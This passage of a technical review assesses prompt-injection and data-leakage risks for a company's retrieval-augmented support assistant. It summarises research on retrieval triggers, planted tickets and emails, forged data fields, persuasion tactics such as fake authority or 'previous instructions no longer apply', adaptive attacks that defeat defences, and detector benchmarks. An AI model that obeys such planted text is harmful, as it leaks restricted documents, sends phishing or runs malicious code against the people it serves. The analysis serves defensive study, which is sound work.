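| Rephrasing sensitive text | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Replacing sensitive text with placeholders | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 58%" refers to percentage points: the privacy score rose from 0.20 to 0.78, almost quadrupling. But the better form of redaction still broke 22 percent of the rules under attack and 17 percent when there was no attack. The true share may be higher, because the researchers detected violations by searching for particular words, such as a doctor's name, and could have missed a paraphrase that gave the same information.

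Al Masoud and colleagues also assume that nobody has planted instructions in the collection. They acknowledge that a malicious passage could disable the redaction, because the redacting model reads the passages. Fennimore cannot make that assumption as long as strangers can submit tickets.

*Permit* leaves the mixed text in the context and adjusts the answering model's internal activity to suit the user's permission level. The researchers tested it on a medical administration dataset with four roles and four permission levels for each, and reported that between 0.0 and 2.5 percent of answers disclosed something beyond the user's level. That rate is much lower than redaction's, but the studies used different data and measures. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models, and the restricted text still reaches the model.

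Fennimore could safely add a learned filter to the permission check if the filter can only remove text that the check has allowed. A mistake might then remove part of an answer the user needed or leave in a detail that the labels permitted anyway, but it could not show the runbook to a customer. Using the filter to release parts of the runbook is riskier, because customers could see every sensitive detail it misses. An engineer could reduce that risk by approving a redacted copy once, before the indexing software adds it to the customers' collection.

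### Permissions built into the embeddings

Another approach builds permissions into the embeddings, the vectors that the search compares. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested three published methods and a combination of two of them in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*. Each access policy has its own secret transformation, such as a rotation, which a trusted server applies to the vectors of the policy's documents and of its users' questions. Vectors given the same rotation keep the angles between them, but a question and a document given different rotations usually end up looking unrelated.

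One method also adds a block of extra numbers to each vector. The block has length *M* and points in the same direction for everything under one policy, at right angles to the blocks of all other policies. If the original question *q* and passage *p* are vectors of length 1, their similarity under the same policy becomes

(*q* · *p* + *M*²) / (1 + *M*²)

Under different policies the blocks contribute nothing, and the similarity is

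(*q*′ · *p*′) / (1 + *M*²)

where *q*′ and *p*′ are the vectors after rotation. Because *q* · *p* is never below −1 and *q*′ · *p*′ is never above 1, every permitted passage ranks above every forbidden one when *M*² − 1 > 1, that is, when *M*² > 2.

This condition ranks the results but does not remove any. If a Fennimore customer may read only three passages and the system always takes the top five, it will still retrieve two forbidden passages. A minimum similarity score could exclude them. The problem could not arise in the experiment because it took ten results at a time and had 400 documents under each policy.

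The researchers divided 3,600 medical documents among nine policies. With no access control, every query returned at least one unauthorised document, and about 86 percent of the retrieved passages were unauthorised. All the transformations they tested eliminated unauthorised results. The share of relevant permitted documents found in the top ten also rose from 28 to 44 percent, but an ideal filter that removed unauthorised documents before ranking did equally well.

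The methods were much weaker at hiding the vectors. The first attacker was a curious cloud provider that stored the transformed vectors but had no keys. It could work out almost perfectly which documents shared a policy by grouping similar vectors. The second was a user of one policy who colluded with the provider to obtain pairs of original and transformed vectors from another policy. With 200 to 400 pairs, this user could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least eight of the top ten search results. Forging a query for the forbidden policy took 200 to 1,800 pairs, depending on the method and the embedding model.

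Nouyep and colleagues describe the second attack as a test of how much protection remains once such pairs are available. The forgery also requires a way to send vectors to the database without going through the trusted server. A Fennimore customer who can only type questions has neither the pairs nor that access, but the results would matter if Fennimore stored its vectors with a provider it did not fully trust. The wrong configuration can also make the search miss results. One published program sets *M* to a billion for a similarity measure other than cosine similarity. When the researchers used that setting with cosine similarity, the differences between scores became too small for the computer to represent, and the search found only 2 percent of the results it should have.

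### Missing labels and missing names

In *Protection Is Not One Event*, a permission filter applied before the search blocked unauthorised documents as long as the labels were complete. The researchers then removed 12.5 percent of the labels and had the system treat unlabelled documents as open to everyone. With those changes, it again copied protected text word for word in 9.4 to 12.5 percent of cases, close to the share of missing labels.

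Fennimore could avoid this by hiding unlabelled documents until someone labels them. A missing label would then leave a user without an answer instead of exposing a document. This would not protect a runbook that someone has wrongly marked as public. The survey also cites Thornton, who found that defences for collections stored as linked entries remained vulnerable when 5 to 10 percent of the labels were randomly corrupted.

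Filters that judge the question work less well when it leaves out names. According to the survey, Byun and colleagues found in 2025 that a company confidentiality filter's recall fell to 74.35 percent when questions left out the project's name, so it missed about a quarter of the questions it should have caught. A Fennimore customer could easily leave out the key terms by accident, asking what staff do when the main copy of the data stops working without mentioning a failover or a runbook. A check on document labels would not be affected, because it ignores the wording of the question.

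A learned filter could help find bad labels by searching the public guides for text that resembles the runbook and sending likely matches to an engineer. The collection would be no worse off if the filter missed a match, and a false alarm would take the engineer a few minutes to check.

### What synthetic collections leave out

The researchers in these experiments assigned the permissions themselves or took them from tidy data, so they knew which users should see each document. A company has no such definitive record. Its access rules may include temporary permissions, individual exceptions and groups within groups, and some of the rules will be out of date. *ARBITER* says that its game data may not capture time limits, inherited roles or access across departments. Nouyep and colleagues gave each of their nine policies the same number of documents, a balance that few companies would have.

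Random errors also differ from real ones. Corrupting one label in ten at random spreads the errors evenly over a collection, whereas one wrong setting on a Fennimore folder could expose every runbook in it and leave the rest of the collection unaffected. Two companies with the same share of wrong labels could therefore face very different losses.

The wider literature has similar gaps. Of the 118 studies of protection covered in *Protection Is Not One Event*, 35 used Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions, while only 12 used the Enron emails, the most common collection of real private records. Improvements were reported in 108 of the studies, but researchers almost always tested their own defences against attacks they had implemented themselves. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found that few state exactly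 what kind of leakage they are trying to prevent.

Synthetic collections are still useful for finding a broken mechanism or comparing two filters on the same questions, but Fennimore cannot use them to estimate how many of its own labels are wrong. For that, it would have to sample its documents, ask the people responsible for them who should have access, and compare the answers with the permissions in the search index.

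## Experiments on instructions hidden in documents and pasted text

Permission filters do not stop a stranger's ticket, because Fennimore's engineers are allowed to read tickets. For an instruction in a ticket to cause harm, four things have to happen. The text must enter the collection, the search must retrieve it, the model must treat it as an instruction, and the result must have an effect, such as an outgoing message or a bad decision by an engineer. The overall chance is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

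P(harm) = P(enters) × P(retrieved) × P(followed) × P(effect)

Many experiments put the malicious text directly into the model's context, which sets the first two probabilities to 1. If the model obeys half the time in such a test, but a real search would find the text for only one question in a hundred, at most 0.5 percent of questions would lead to harm.

### Getting a ticket retrieved

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, concentrated on retrieval. They divided a planted document into an attack fragment, which carries the instruction, and a trigger fragment, a short string that makes the search select the document. If *t* is the trigger and *a* the attack fragment, the document enters the top five results when

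similarity(*q*, *t* + *a*) > *s*₅

Here *s*₅ is the similarity between the question and the fifth-closest legitimate passage. The attacker cannot see *s*₅, so their software tries thousands of candidate triggers and keeps refining the ones that bring the document closest to the question.

The attacker in this experiment could add one document but could not read the rest of the collection or look inside any model. The attacker had to know the question in advance and have access to the embedding model. Companies such as OpenAI sell that access to anyone. Building a trigger for one question cost between $0.21 and $0.76.

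Chang and colleagues took 100 questions from each of 11 public collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. Without a trigger, the search never retrieved the attack fragment. With a trigger of five to ten tokens, it retrieved the attack document for nearly every question in seven of the collections. Two harder collections required about 15 tokens, with retrieval typically above 80 percent. Collection size made no visible difference, but retrieval was harder to achieve when legitimate documents closely matched the question, because close matches raise *s*₅. An attack on questions about failover, which Fennimore covers in many pages, would therefore be harder than one on a subject it has barely documented.

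The abstract reports near-100 percent retrieval across 11 collections and eight embedding models, but the researchers compared all eight models on only one collection, a set of financial questions. They also found that a trigger built for one model may fail on another. Triggers built with a small open model worked only 10 percent of the time against OpenAI's model, while those built with OpenAI's model worked an average of 74 percent of the time across the models tested. A stranger who doesn't know which embedding model Fennimore uses would have to guess which one to build a trigger for.

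Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and an attacker who prepared for several wordings made up the loss. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that add keyword search or reorder the results with another model, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack.

### From retrieval to effect

The same researchers tested the full attack on a collection of Enron emails. They wrote ten questions that the owner of a mailbox might ask, planted one malicious email for each, and ran every test five times. The assistant used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could search the mailbox, send email and run programs. The table shows the results when the planted email contained both a trigger and a copy of the question.

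| Attacker's aim | Email retrieved | Aim achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Make the assistant give a chosen answer | 100% | 16% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 100% | 84% |
| Copy the planted instructions into an outgoing email | 100% | 18% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 98% |
| Run a program that steals login keys | 100% | 2% |
| The same, with several cooperating assistants | 100% | 80% |

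Retrieval was almost certain in every case, but the attack's success rate ranged from 2 to 98 percent. GPT-4o usually refused to run the suspicious program when it worked alone. When several assistants divided the work, the one that ran programs received the request from another assistant, without the original email. Chang and colleagues suggest that this made the request look harmless.

In this mailbox, an attacker didn't always need a specially built trigger. In four of the five tests with GPT-4o, copying the expected question into the email was enough to get the email retrieved every time. In the other test, this worked 56 percent of the time, partly because the assistant reworded questions before searching. A company with a small collection should not rely on the finding that attack text without a trigger is never retrieved.

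The researchers also tested a simpler system that only answers questions, using 11 open models. One planted document made most of them answer "Yes" to almost any question, and models trained to follow requests were generally more vulnerable. All these models are old by 2026 standards. A newer answering model would not change the retrieval results much, because those depend on the embedding model, but it could be far less likely to obey planted instructions.

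### Altering the question as well

In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the attacker add text to every question, for example through a compromised browser extension, and plant a few passages in the collection. Because the attacker could change each question, there was no need to predict it.

The added text contains a question chosen by the attacker and an instruction to answer it instead of the user's question. The planted passages repeat the attacker's question and support a false answer. The added text moves the vector *q* towards these passages, so the search retrieves them and gives the model apparent evidence for the false answer. At Fennimore, an engineer could ask about disk space and receive a false statement about failover.

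Wang and colleagues tested eight models on three public question sets, with five planted passages and five retrieved passages per question. On average, the attacker's false answer appeared in 98 percent of responses. An earlier attack, in which the attacker had to know each question to plant passages tailored to it, reached 92 percent. An attack that only altered the question reached about 3 percent, and one that only planted general-purpose passages reached about 2 percent.

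On two of the question sets, two planted passages were enough for a success rate above 95 percent. On the third, the rate rose from about 30 percent with one passage to over 90 percent with five. Retrieving more passages sometimes made the attack less effective. For one model, the success rate fell from 97 to 82 percent when the system retrieved ten passages instead of five.

The tested system was unprotected. Its prompt did not separate retrieved text from instructions or warn the model about planted commands, and some models outside the main comparison refused consistently. The 98 percent figure is based on only three targets, because each question set had one target question and one false answer. The attack also requires a lot of access, since an attacker who controls a browser extension can probably already read the engineer's screen.

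The experiment is still relevant to pasted text, because a forum note that an engineer pastes into the question box becomes part of the text that the system turns into *q*. A stranger's note could influence which passages the assistant finds as well as what it does with them. Wang and colleagues did not test pasted notes, where the added text would be longer and the engineer might notice it.

### How injected text persuades a model

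Attackers use a small number of approaches, often several at once.

| What the attacker does | How it might look in a ticket |
|---|---|
| Claims higher authority | A paragraph styled as a message from Fennimore's operators |
| Declares earlier rules superseded | A notice that the assistant's previous instructions no longer apply |
| Pretends the task is finished | What looks like a completed answer, followed by a new task |
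| Poses as a required procedure | A step that the assistant supposedly must complete before answering |
| Hides from human readers | Text that software can read but a person viewing the ticket will not notice |

Wang and colleagues combined a false sign that the task was complete with an order to disregard earlier instructions. Chang and colleagues made models answer "Yes" using text that described every other passage as unreliable. Hiding the text keeps the engineer from noticing it but, unlike the other four approaches, does nothing to persuade the model.

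Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, searched automatically for text that would defeat particular defences. Against models trained to resist injection, the successful text usually imitated a system prompt. Against other defences, it often presented the malicious step as a requirement for completing the user's own request. The second approach is a problem for Fennimore because a false step does not stand out among the many required steps in real runbooks.

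Hidden instructions written as plain commands now rarely work on well-trained models. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried 935 standard injections on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, with no added defence. Only about two (0.2 percent) succeeded. The tests came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an assistant handles email, files, travel and payments while reading text planted by an attacker.

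Choi and colleagues disguised false information as trusted data, and 49.1 percent of their 108 attacks succeeded. In a ticket system, for example, the model receives both the ticket's text, which an attacker can write, and details such as the sender's name, which the software supplies. An attacker who imitates the marks that separate these fields can make the model read part of the text as a second ticket from someone else. The model then continues with the user's task but relies on a false sender or a false record of earlier steps.

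Claims of authority and false reports that a task was finished therefore still worked on this model when the attacker presented them as data. In demonstrations on commercial coding assistants, a forged author name made a stranger's comment look like a maintainer's request, and a forged tool result led the assistant to treat a piece of code as already reviewed. The main published attack success rates for models released in 2026 combine many kinds of attack, so they do not show which approach accounts for the remaining successes.

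### Training and marking against an attacker who adapts

Two defences try to make the model itself ignore planted commands. Developers can train it to rank instructions by source, as the instruction hierarchy does, or mark the untrusted text in the context and tell the model not to obey anything inside the marks. Spotlighting is a well-known version of marking.

Filtering and adding marks and warnings both look effective against a fixed list of attacks. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested 847 attacks on seven models, mostly from 2023. A filter cut the success rate from 73.2 to 41.0 percent, and adding marks and warnings cut it to 23.4 percent. They acknowledge that attackers could adapt to these defences, which a fixed list cannot measure.

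Nasr and colleagues measured this. In their search attack, a language model wrote a text to plant, then repeatedly revised it based on how the defended assistant reacted, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The fixed attack in the table is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training against injections.

| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median attempts until success | Harmless tasks completed |
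|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with marking | 28% | 99% | 14 | 39% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with marking | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini with marking | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |

The extra training raised the number of attempts a successful attack needed from 14 to 37, but almost every attack still succeeded eventually. Marking made little difference on Llama or Gemini but lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent. Nasr and colleagues believe that an attacker with a bigger budget could overcome this model too. The median number of attempts leaves out scenarios in which all 800 attempts failed, so it understates the effort needed against GPT-5 Mini.

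Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, some of them against misuse other than prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios where people could be compared with the automated search, which succeeded in 69 percent of them.

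Competitors could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions after each attempt, and the automated search also learned from the assistant's reactions. A stranger who submits a ticket to Fennimore would lack this feedback and may never find out what the engineer saw. But if Fennimore uses a commercial model, the stranger can buy access to the same model, build a similar assistant and practise on it before submitting anything.

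### Fixing the plan first

CaMeL, a design from 2025, sets the assistant's actions before any model reads untrusted text, so it does not rely on the model to recognise an attack. *SPA* (2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model extracts information from the untrusted documents, but it cannot change the program or use any tools.

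Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to find the latest ticket about failover and send its author the estimated duration from the status guide. The planning model writes a four-step program that finds the ticket, extracts the author's address, looks up the estimate and sends the email. If the ticket also contains an instruction to attach the runbook, the quarantined model may read that instruction, but the program has no step that opens the runbook.

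The ticket can still affect the information the program uses. If it causes the quarantined model to extract the wrong address, the planned email goes to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its origin and checks the label before every action. A rule might forbid the assistant from emailing an address taken from the body of a ticket, or require the engineer to confirm the address first.

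Choi and colleagues tested three versions with GPT-5.2. Ordinary injected instructions almost never worked on any of them, or on GPT-5.2 alone. Attacks with disguised data succeeded 49.1 percent of the time without a defence. Separating the two models reduced the rate to 25.0 percent. Adding labels and rules reduced it only slightly further, to 23.1 percent, because a programming error dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. A strict version that also tracks indirect influence, such as an untrusted value deciding whether a step runs, stopped all 108 attacks.

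The strict version completed 36.5 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5 percent for the undefended assistant. Many office tasks require the assistant to read something before it can decide what to do next. For example, when an engineer asks the assistant to do whatever a ticket requests, its next steps depend on what the ticket's author wrote. *Learning to Inject* (2026) likewise argues that fixed plans give up much of the flexibility that makes these assistants useful.

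Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their comparison because their attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. When the plan does not depend on the untrusted text, no wording of that text can add an action. This guarantee is stronger than any that training or marking provides, but it covers fewer tasks and depends on the surrounding software. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and that Python's features make it hard to prove strong guarantees about information flow.

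*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes judging a system against an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The comparison isolates the harm caused by obeying an injection. If a ticket simply gives a false time for a failover, both systems might repeat it, so the mistake would not count as a successful injection. For an assistant that only answers questions, the plan is nearly always to search, read and answer, so the main danger left is false information.

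Asking the user to approve each sensitive action is less demanding than strict tracking. *Learning to Inject* reports that Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting in AgentDojo, which prevented the attack from running as intended. But approval helps only if the user sees accurate information. When Choi and colleagues forged a record of a completed code review, the coding assistants asked for permission to accept the code but repeated the false record in the explanation they displayed.

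### Published figures for recent models

Some of the system cards that AI companies publish to report a model's abilities and risks now include prompt injection tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, July 2026) reproduced a comparison of an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
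|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The rate with a single attempt was 0.2 percent for Opus 5 and 0.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The security firm Gray Swan created the test, but Anthropic published these results, including the figures for its competitors. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* provides the nearest comparison for a Google model, an older Gray Swan test in which attack rates for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached as high as 92 percent. The two tests used different numbers of attempts and possibly different attacks, so their results cannot be ranked together.

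The success of a prompt injection can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed, even without added safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

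Anthropic also tested models that browse the web, using an attacker that adapted its text and had 100 attempts in each environment. For Opus 4.5, 8.0 percent of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6 percent with older safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. The rates for the three other models without safeguards were 12.0 to 13.8 percent, so the improved safeguards made more difference than the choice of model.

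According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. Even a perfect score in 129 scenarios leaves room for some failures. If the scenarios were a random sample of similar situations, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent would still be consistent with that result at the usual 95 percent level of confidence:

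1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023

Attackers do not choose situations at random, so the calculation says nothing about a new kind of attack that the test did not include.

### One attempt and a determined attacker

A success rate per attempt is the share of attacks that succeed, while a rate per attacker is the share of attackers who succeed at least once. For Opus 4.5, The Decoder gives a success rate of 4.7 percent for one very strong attack. If attempts were independent, the rate would be about 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 percent. A company that looked only at the 4.7 percent figure would badly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker, though it would overestimate that risk if it assumed attempts were independent.

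The prediction overshoots because some targets are easier than others. If target *i* has its own success rate *p*ᵢ, the average over *m* targets after *k* attempts is

(1/*m*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*]

In an extreme case, attacks always work on one target in twenty and never on the others, so the success rate is 5 percent whether the attacker makes one attempt or a thousand. Since attackers also learn from their failures, no one can calculate a determined attacker's success rate from a single-attempt rate. Testers have to measure it and report how many attempts they allowed and what the attacker could observe.

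Headline success rates do not always account for how many attempts an attacker gets. Anthropic's browser attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the 1.4 percent is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. The share of determined attackers who would eventually succeed could be higher.

An attacker who plants a ticket also gets repeated chances without further work, because the ticket stays in Fennimore's collection and the model may follow its instructions whenever a question retrieves it. If each retrieval had an independent 0.2 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 500 retrievals would be about 63 percent. The chances are probably not independent, because the ticket's text is the same each time and the model may consistently ignore its instructions. But the questions around it change, so one failed attempt does not prove that the ticket is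 harmless.

### What laboratory rates leave unknown

All these figures measure what happens once someone has written an attack. They do not measure how many people submit malicious tickets to companies like Fennimore, how often those tickets appear in answers, or how many attackers would make 15 attempts. Two companies using the same model could have identical laboratory scores even if one receives hundreds of planted tickets a year and the other none.

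Researchers also choose tasks in which an attack could succeed. AgentDojo gives its assistant tools to send messages or make payments, so obeying a planted instruction usually has a visible effect. An attacker has fewer ways to benefit from an assistant that can only display text to an engineer. But researchers know what their planted text was meant to achieve, while a company may never notice that a wrong answer came from an instruction in a ticket.

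A model's score also doesn't transfer directly to a product built on it. The same GPT-4o model ran the key-stealing program in 2 percent of trials as a single assistant and 80 percent as part of a group. Fennimore would have to test its own assistant, with its own search system and tools, to find out which of those situations it resembles. Those tests would show how the assistant responds to the attacks tried, but Fennimore would still need evidence from actual use to estimate how often anyone attempts them.

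## Tests of detectors on injected and ordinary instructions

A detector is software that reads a text and estimates whether it contains an injected instruction. Most detectors are small classifiers that give each text a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Fennimore could run one on every user message and retrieved passage before it reaches the model, without changing the model.

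Most sentences in a runbook are commands, such as "Stop writes to the main database." A detector that flagged every imperative sentence would flag the whole runbook, and it would still miss a ticket whose request is worded as a statement.

### Four questions about a command

A person who finds a command in a text can ask who wrote it, whom it addresses, whether it serves the user's request, and what it would make the assistant do. The table applies these questions to four texts at Fennimore.

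| Text | Who wrote it | Whom it addresses | Does it serve the user's request? | What would it make the assistant do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A runbook step, retrieved when an engineer asks how to start a failover | Fennimore's engineers | The engineer on call | Yes | Describe the step |
| An attack quoted in a security lesson that an engineer wants explained | An attacker, quoted by a trainer | Some other assistant | Yes, as an example | Nothing, unless the model mistakes the quotation for an order |
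| A pasted ticket with a planted request for internal machine names | A stranger | Any AI system that reads it | No | Disclose the names |
| A customer's demand that the assistant drop its rules and print the runbook | The customer | Fennimore's assistant | It is the user's request | Disclose a restricted document |

No single check is enough to identify injected instructions. Checking whether a command serves the user's request catches the planted ticket but not the customer's demand, which has to be compared with the operator's rules. Checking whom the text is addressed to would cast suspicion on the status guide's harmless request that AI systems quote the latest figures. Checking that the author is trusted isn't enough either, because an intruder may have altered the runbook.

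Fennimore's records show who submitted a ticket, and the conversation shows what the engineer wanted. A detector that receives only the passage has to infer both from the wording.

### Aligned, misaligned or no instruction

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, built a detector that compares each text with the instruction that has priority over it. It compares a user's message with the system prompt, and the output of a tool with the user's message. The detector then assigns the text to one of three classes:

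- A misaligned instruction tries to override the task that the higher-priority instruction sets.
- An aligned instruction is consistent with that task.
- A text with no instruction neither reinforces nor contradicts it.

In one example, the system prompt tells a coding assistant to avoid infinite loops. If a user only asks for a function that tests for prime numbers, the message falls into the third class, neither aligned nor misaligned, even though it is a request. Adding a reminder to avoid infinite loops makes the message aligned, and saying that infinite loops are acceptable makes it misaligned. Older detectors generally treat any instruction in a document as an attack, so they have no separate class for a runbook step that answers an engineer's question.

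AlignSentinel uses a language model's attention weights, numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes a later one. A model computes these weights in *L* layers, each with *H* separate sets called heads. For token *i* of the text *x* and token *j* of the higher-priority instruction *s*, the detector collects all the weights in a vector **z**ᵢⱼ of *L* × *H* numbers. The simpler of two versions averages these vectors over all pairs of tokens:

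**z̄** = (1 / (|*x*| · |*s*|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ **z**ᵢⱼ

The first version averages the vectors, and a small classifier turns the average into a probability for each class. The second version passes each vector through a small network before averaging, which preserves patterns that averaging them directly would blur. Attention to the higher-priority instruction was generally weaker when the text contained a misaligned instruction.

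The researchers had GPT-4o write examples for 80 imaginary assistants in eight fields, such as shopping and coding. They trained the detector on eight assistants in each field and tested it on the other two. In the main comparison, with the small open model Qwen3-8B, the detector missed at most 1 percent of misaligned instructions in any field and flagged at most 1 percent of harmless texts. Elsewhere in the paper, average error rates across three small open models reach 5 percent. Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, raised almost no false alarms on the same examples but missed 70 to 100 percent of the injections in tool outputs.

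GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples, so the test resembled the training data. On IHEval, a benchmark from other researchers, the simpler version missed 10 to 16 percent of user messages that conflicted with the system prompt, and the second version missed 4 to 10 percent. Both missed at most 3 percent on tool outputs. Jia and colleagues suggest that the user messages were harder because IHEval's system prompts often contain a single rule, such as a ban on commas, with no description of the assistant's job.

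They also let an attacker adjust the injected text over 50 rounds to lower the detector's score. The simpler version's miss rate rose from zero to 5–8 percent, while the share of attacks that worked on the model fell from 41–49 percent to 17–20 percent. Adjusting the text to evade the detector therefore weakened the attacks, though a longer search might find better ones.

The three classes don't account for who wrote the instruction. If a stranger's ticket recommends a dangerous command as the first step of a failover, and an engineer asks how to start one, the detector could classify the instruction as aligned because it is consistent with the question. Conversely, an attack quoted in a security lesson fits the definition of a misaligned instruction, even though nobody wants the assistant to obey it.

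### Scores on unfamiliar data

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. AgentDojo simulates office tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

Each task in the last two comes with a correct sequence of tool calls. Liu ran these calls without a language model or an attack, so every output was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again, and counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. In τ-bench, the attacks were in product names, which a seller might control.

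For the recall figures, Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1 percent of the harmless texts in that benchmark. The last two columns use the detectors' default thresholds.

| Detector | Recall, BIPIA | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
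| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but caught about one in fifty AgentDojo injections. Detector rankings on the two benchmarks were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order. False positive rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench.

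PIGuard's training data explains much of its BIPIA score. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in the data, but none of the attacks used in the main test. The data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts without a tool output around them. PIGuard caught 52.1 percent of the tool outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8 percent of those containing attacks it had not. Having seen an attack's wording evidently did not help when the surrounding text had a different form. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks after training on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

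The detectors often raised false alarms for reasons unrelated to commands. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a tool output that only confirmed a password change. Removing the field names from AgentDojo outputs cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0 to 6.7 percent, with almost no change in recall at the default threshold. ProtectAI v2, another detector, flagged only 0.5 percent of ordinary web pages but 30.1 percent of AgentDojo outputs. Fennimore would therefore have to test detectors on its own runbooks and tickets, in the format its assistant receives.

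A false positive rate per text also understates how many users notice. PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, but 59.8 percent of the tasks included at least one flagged output. If Fennimore's assistant retrieves five passages per question and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 5 percent of questions would be affected:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

Liu used only fixed attacks and therefore treats the recall figures as upper limits. Each threshold was also set using the same harmless texts as the test, an advantage that Fennimore would not have with next month's tickets.

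### Missed attacks with reassuring scores

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a company can catch what a detector misses by having someone review the texts just below the threshold. Biswas tested ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, with each threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless messages in a collection of direct prompts. Biswas then tested the detectors at the same thresholds on other kinds of text, including emails and tables with a planted instruction at the end.

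If *pᵢ* is the score of attack *i* and *M* is the set of attacks that the detector missed, the study's measure of severity is

*S* = (1 / |*M*|) Σ (1 − *pᵢ*), summed over the attacks in *M*

Miss rates ranged from 1 to 97 percent depending on the detector and the type of text, but severity was always between 0.99 and 1.00, meaning that the missed attacks scored about 0.01 or less on average. A reviewer who checked only borderline cases would therefore rarely see them.

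All three detectors had trouble with harmlessly worded instructions that changed the form of the answer, such as instructions to translate or encode it. Biswas compared harmful and harmless wording, both as separate messages and inside ordinary documents. The detectors responded to harmful-sounding content, not to instructions that appeared where they did not belong. At Fennimore, a polite request for the failover steps could score lower than a training document about cyberattacks.

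Biswas also gave the documents to two small Qwen models, and the detectors had missed most of the injections that the models followed.

A common test of a detector's scores can hide this problem. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of texts with a score of 0.2 are attacks. Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of only 0.062 on documents with scams or misinformation planted in them, but the error on the attacks alone was 0.907. The test contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. Even if the detector gave every attack a score of zero, those mistakes could add only about 0.07 to the overall error:

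60 / (60 + 778) ≈ 0.07

In a company where attacks are much rarer, the same mistakes would almost vanish from the average.

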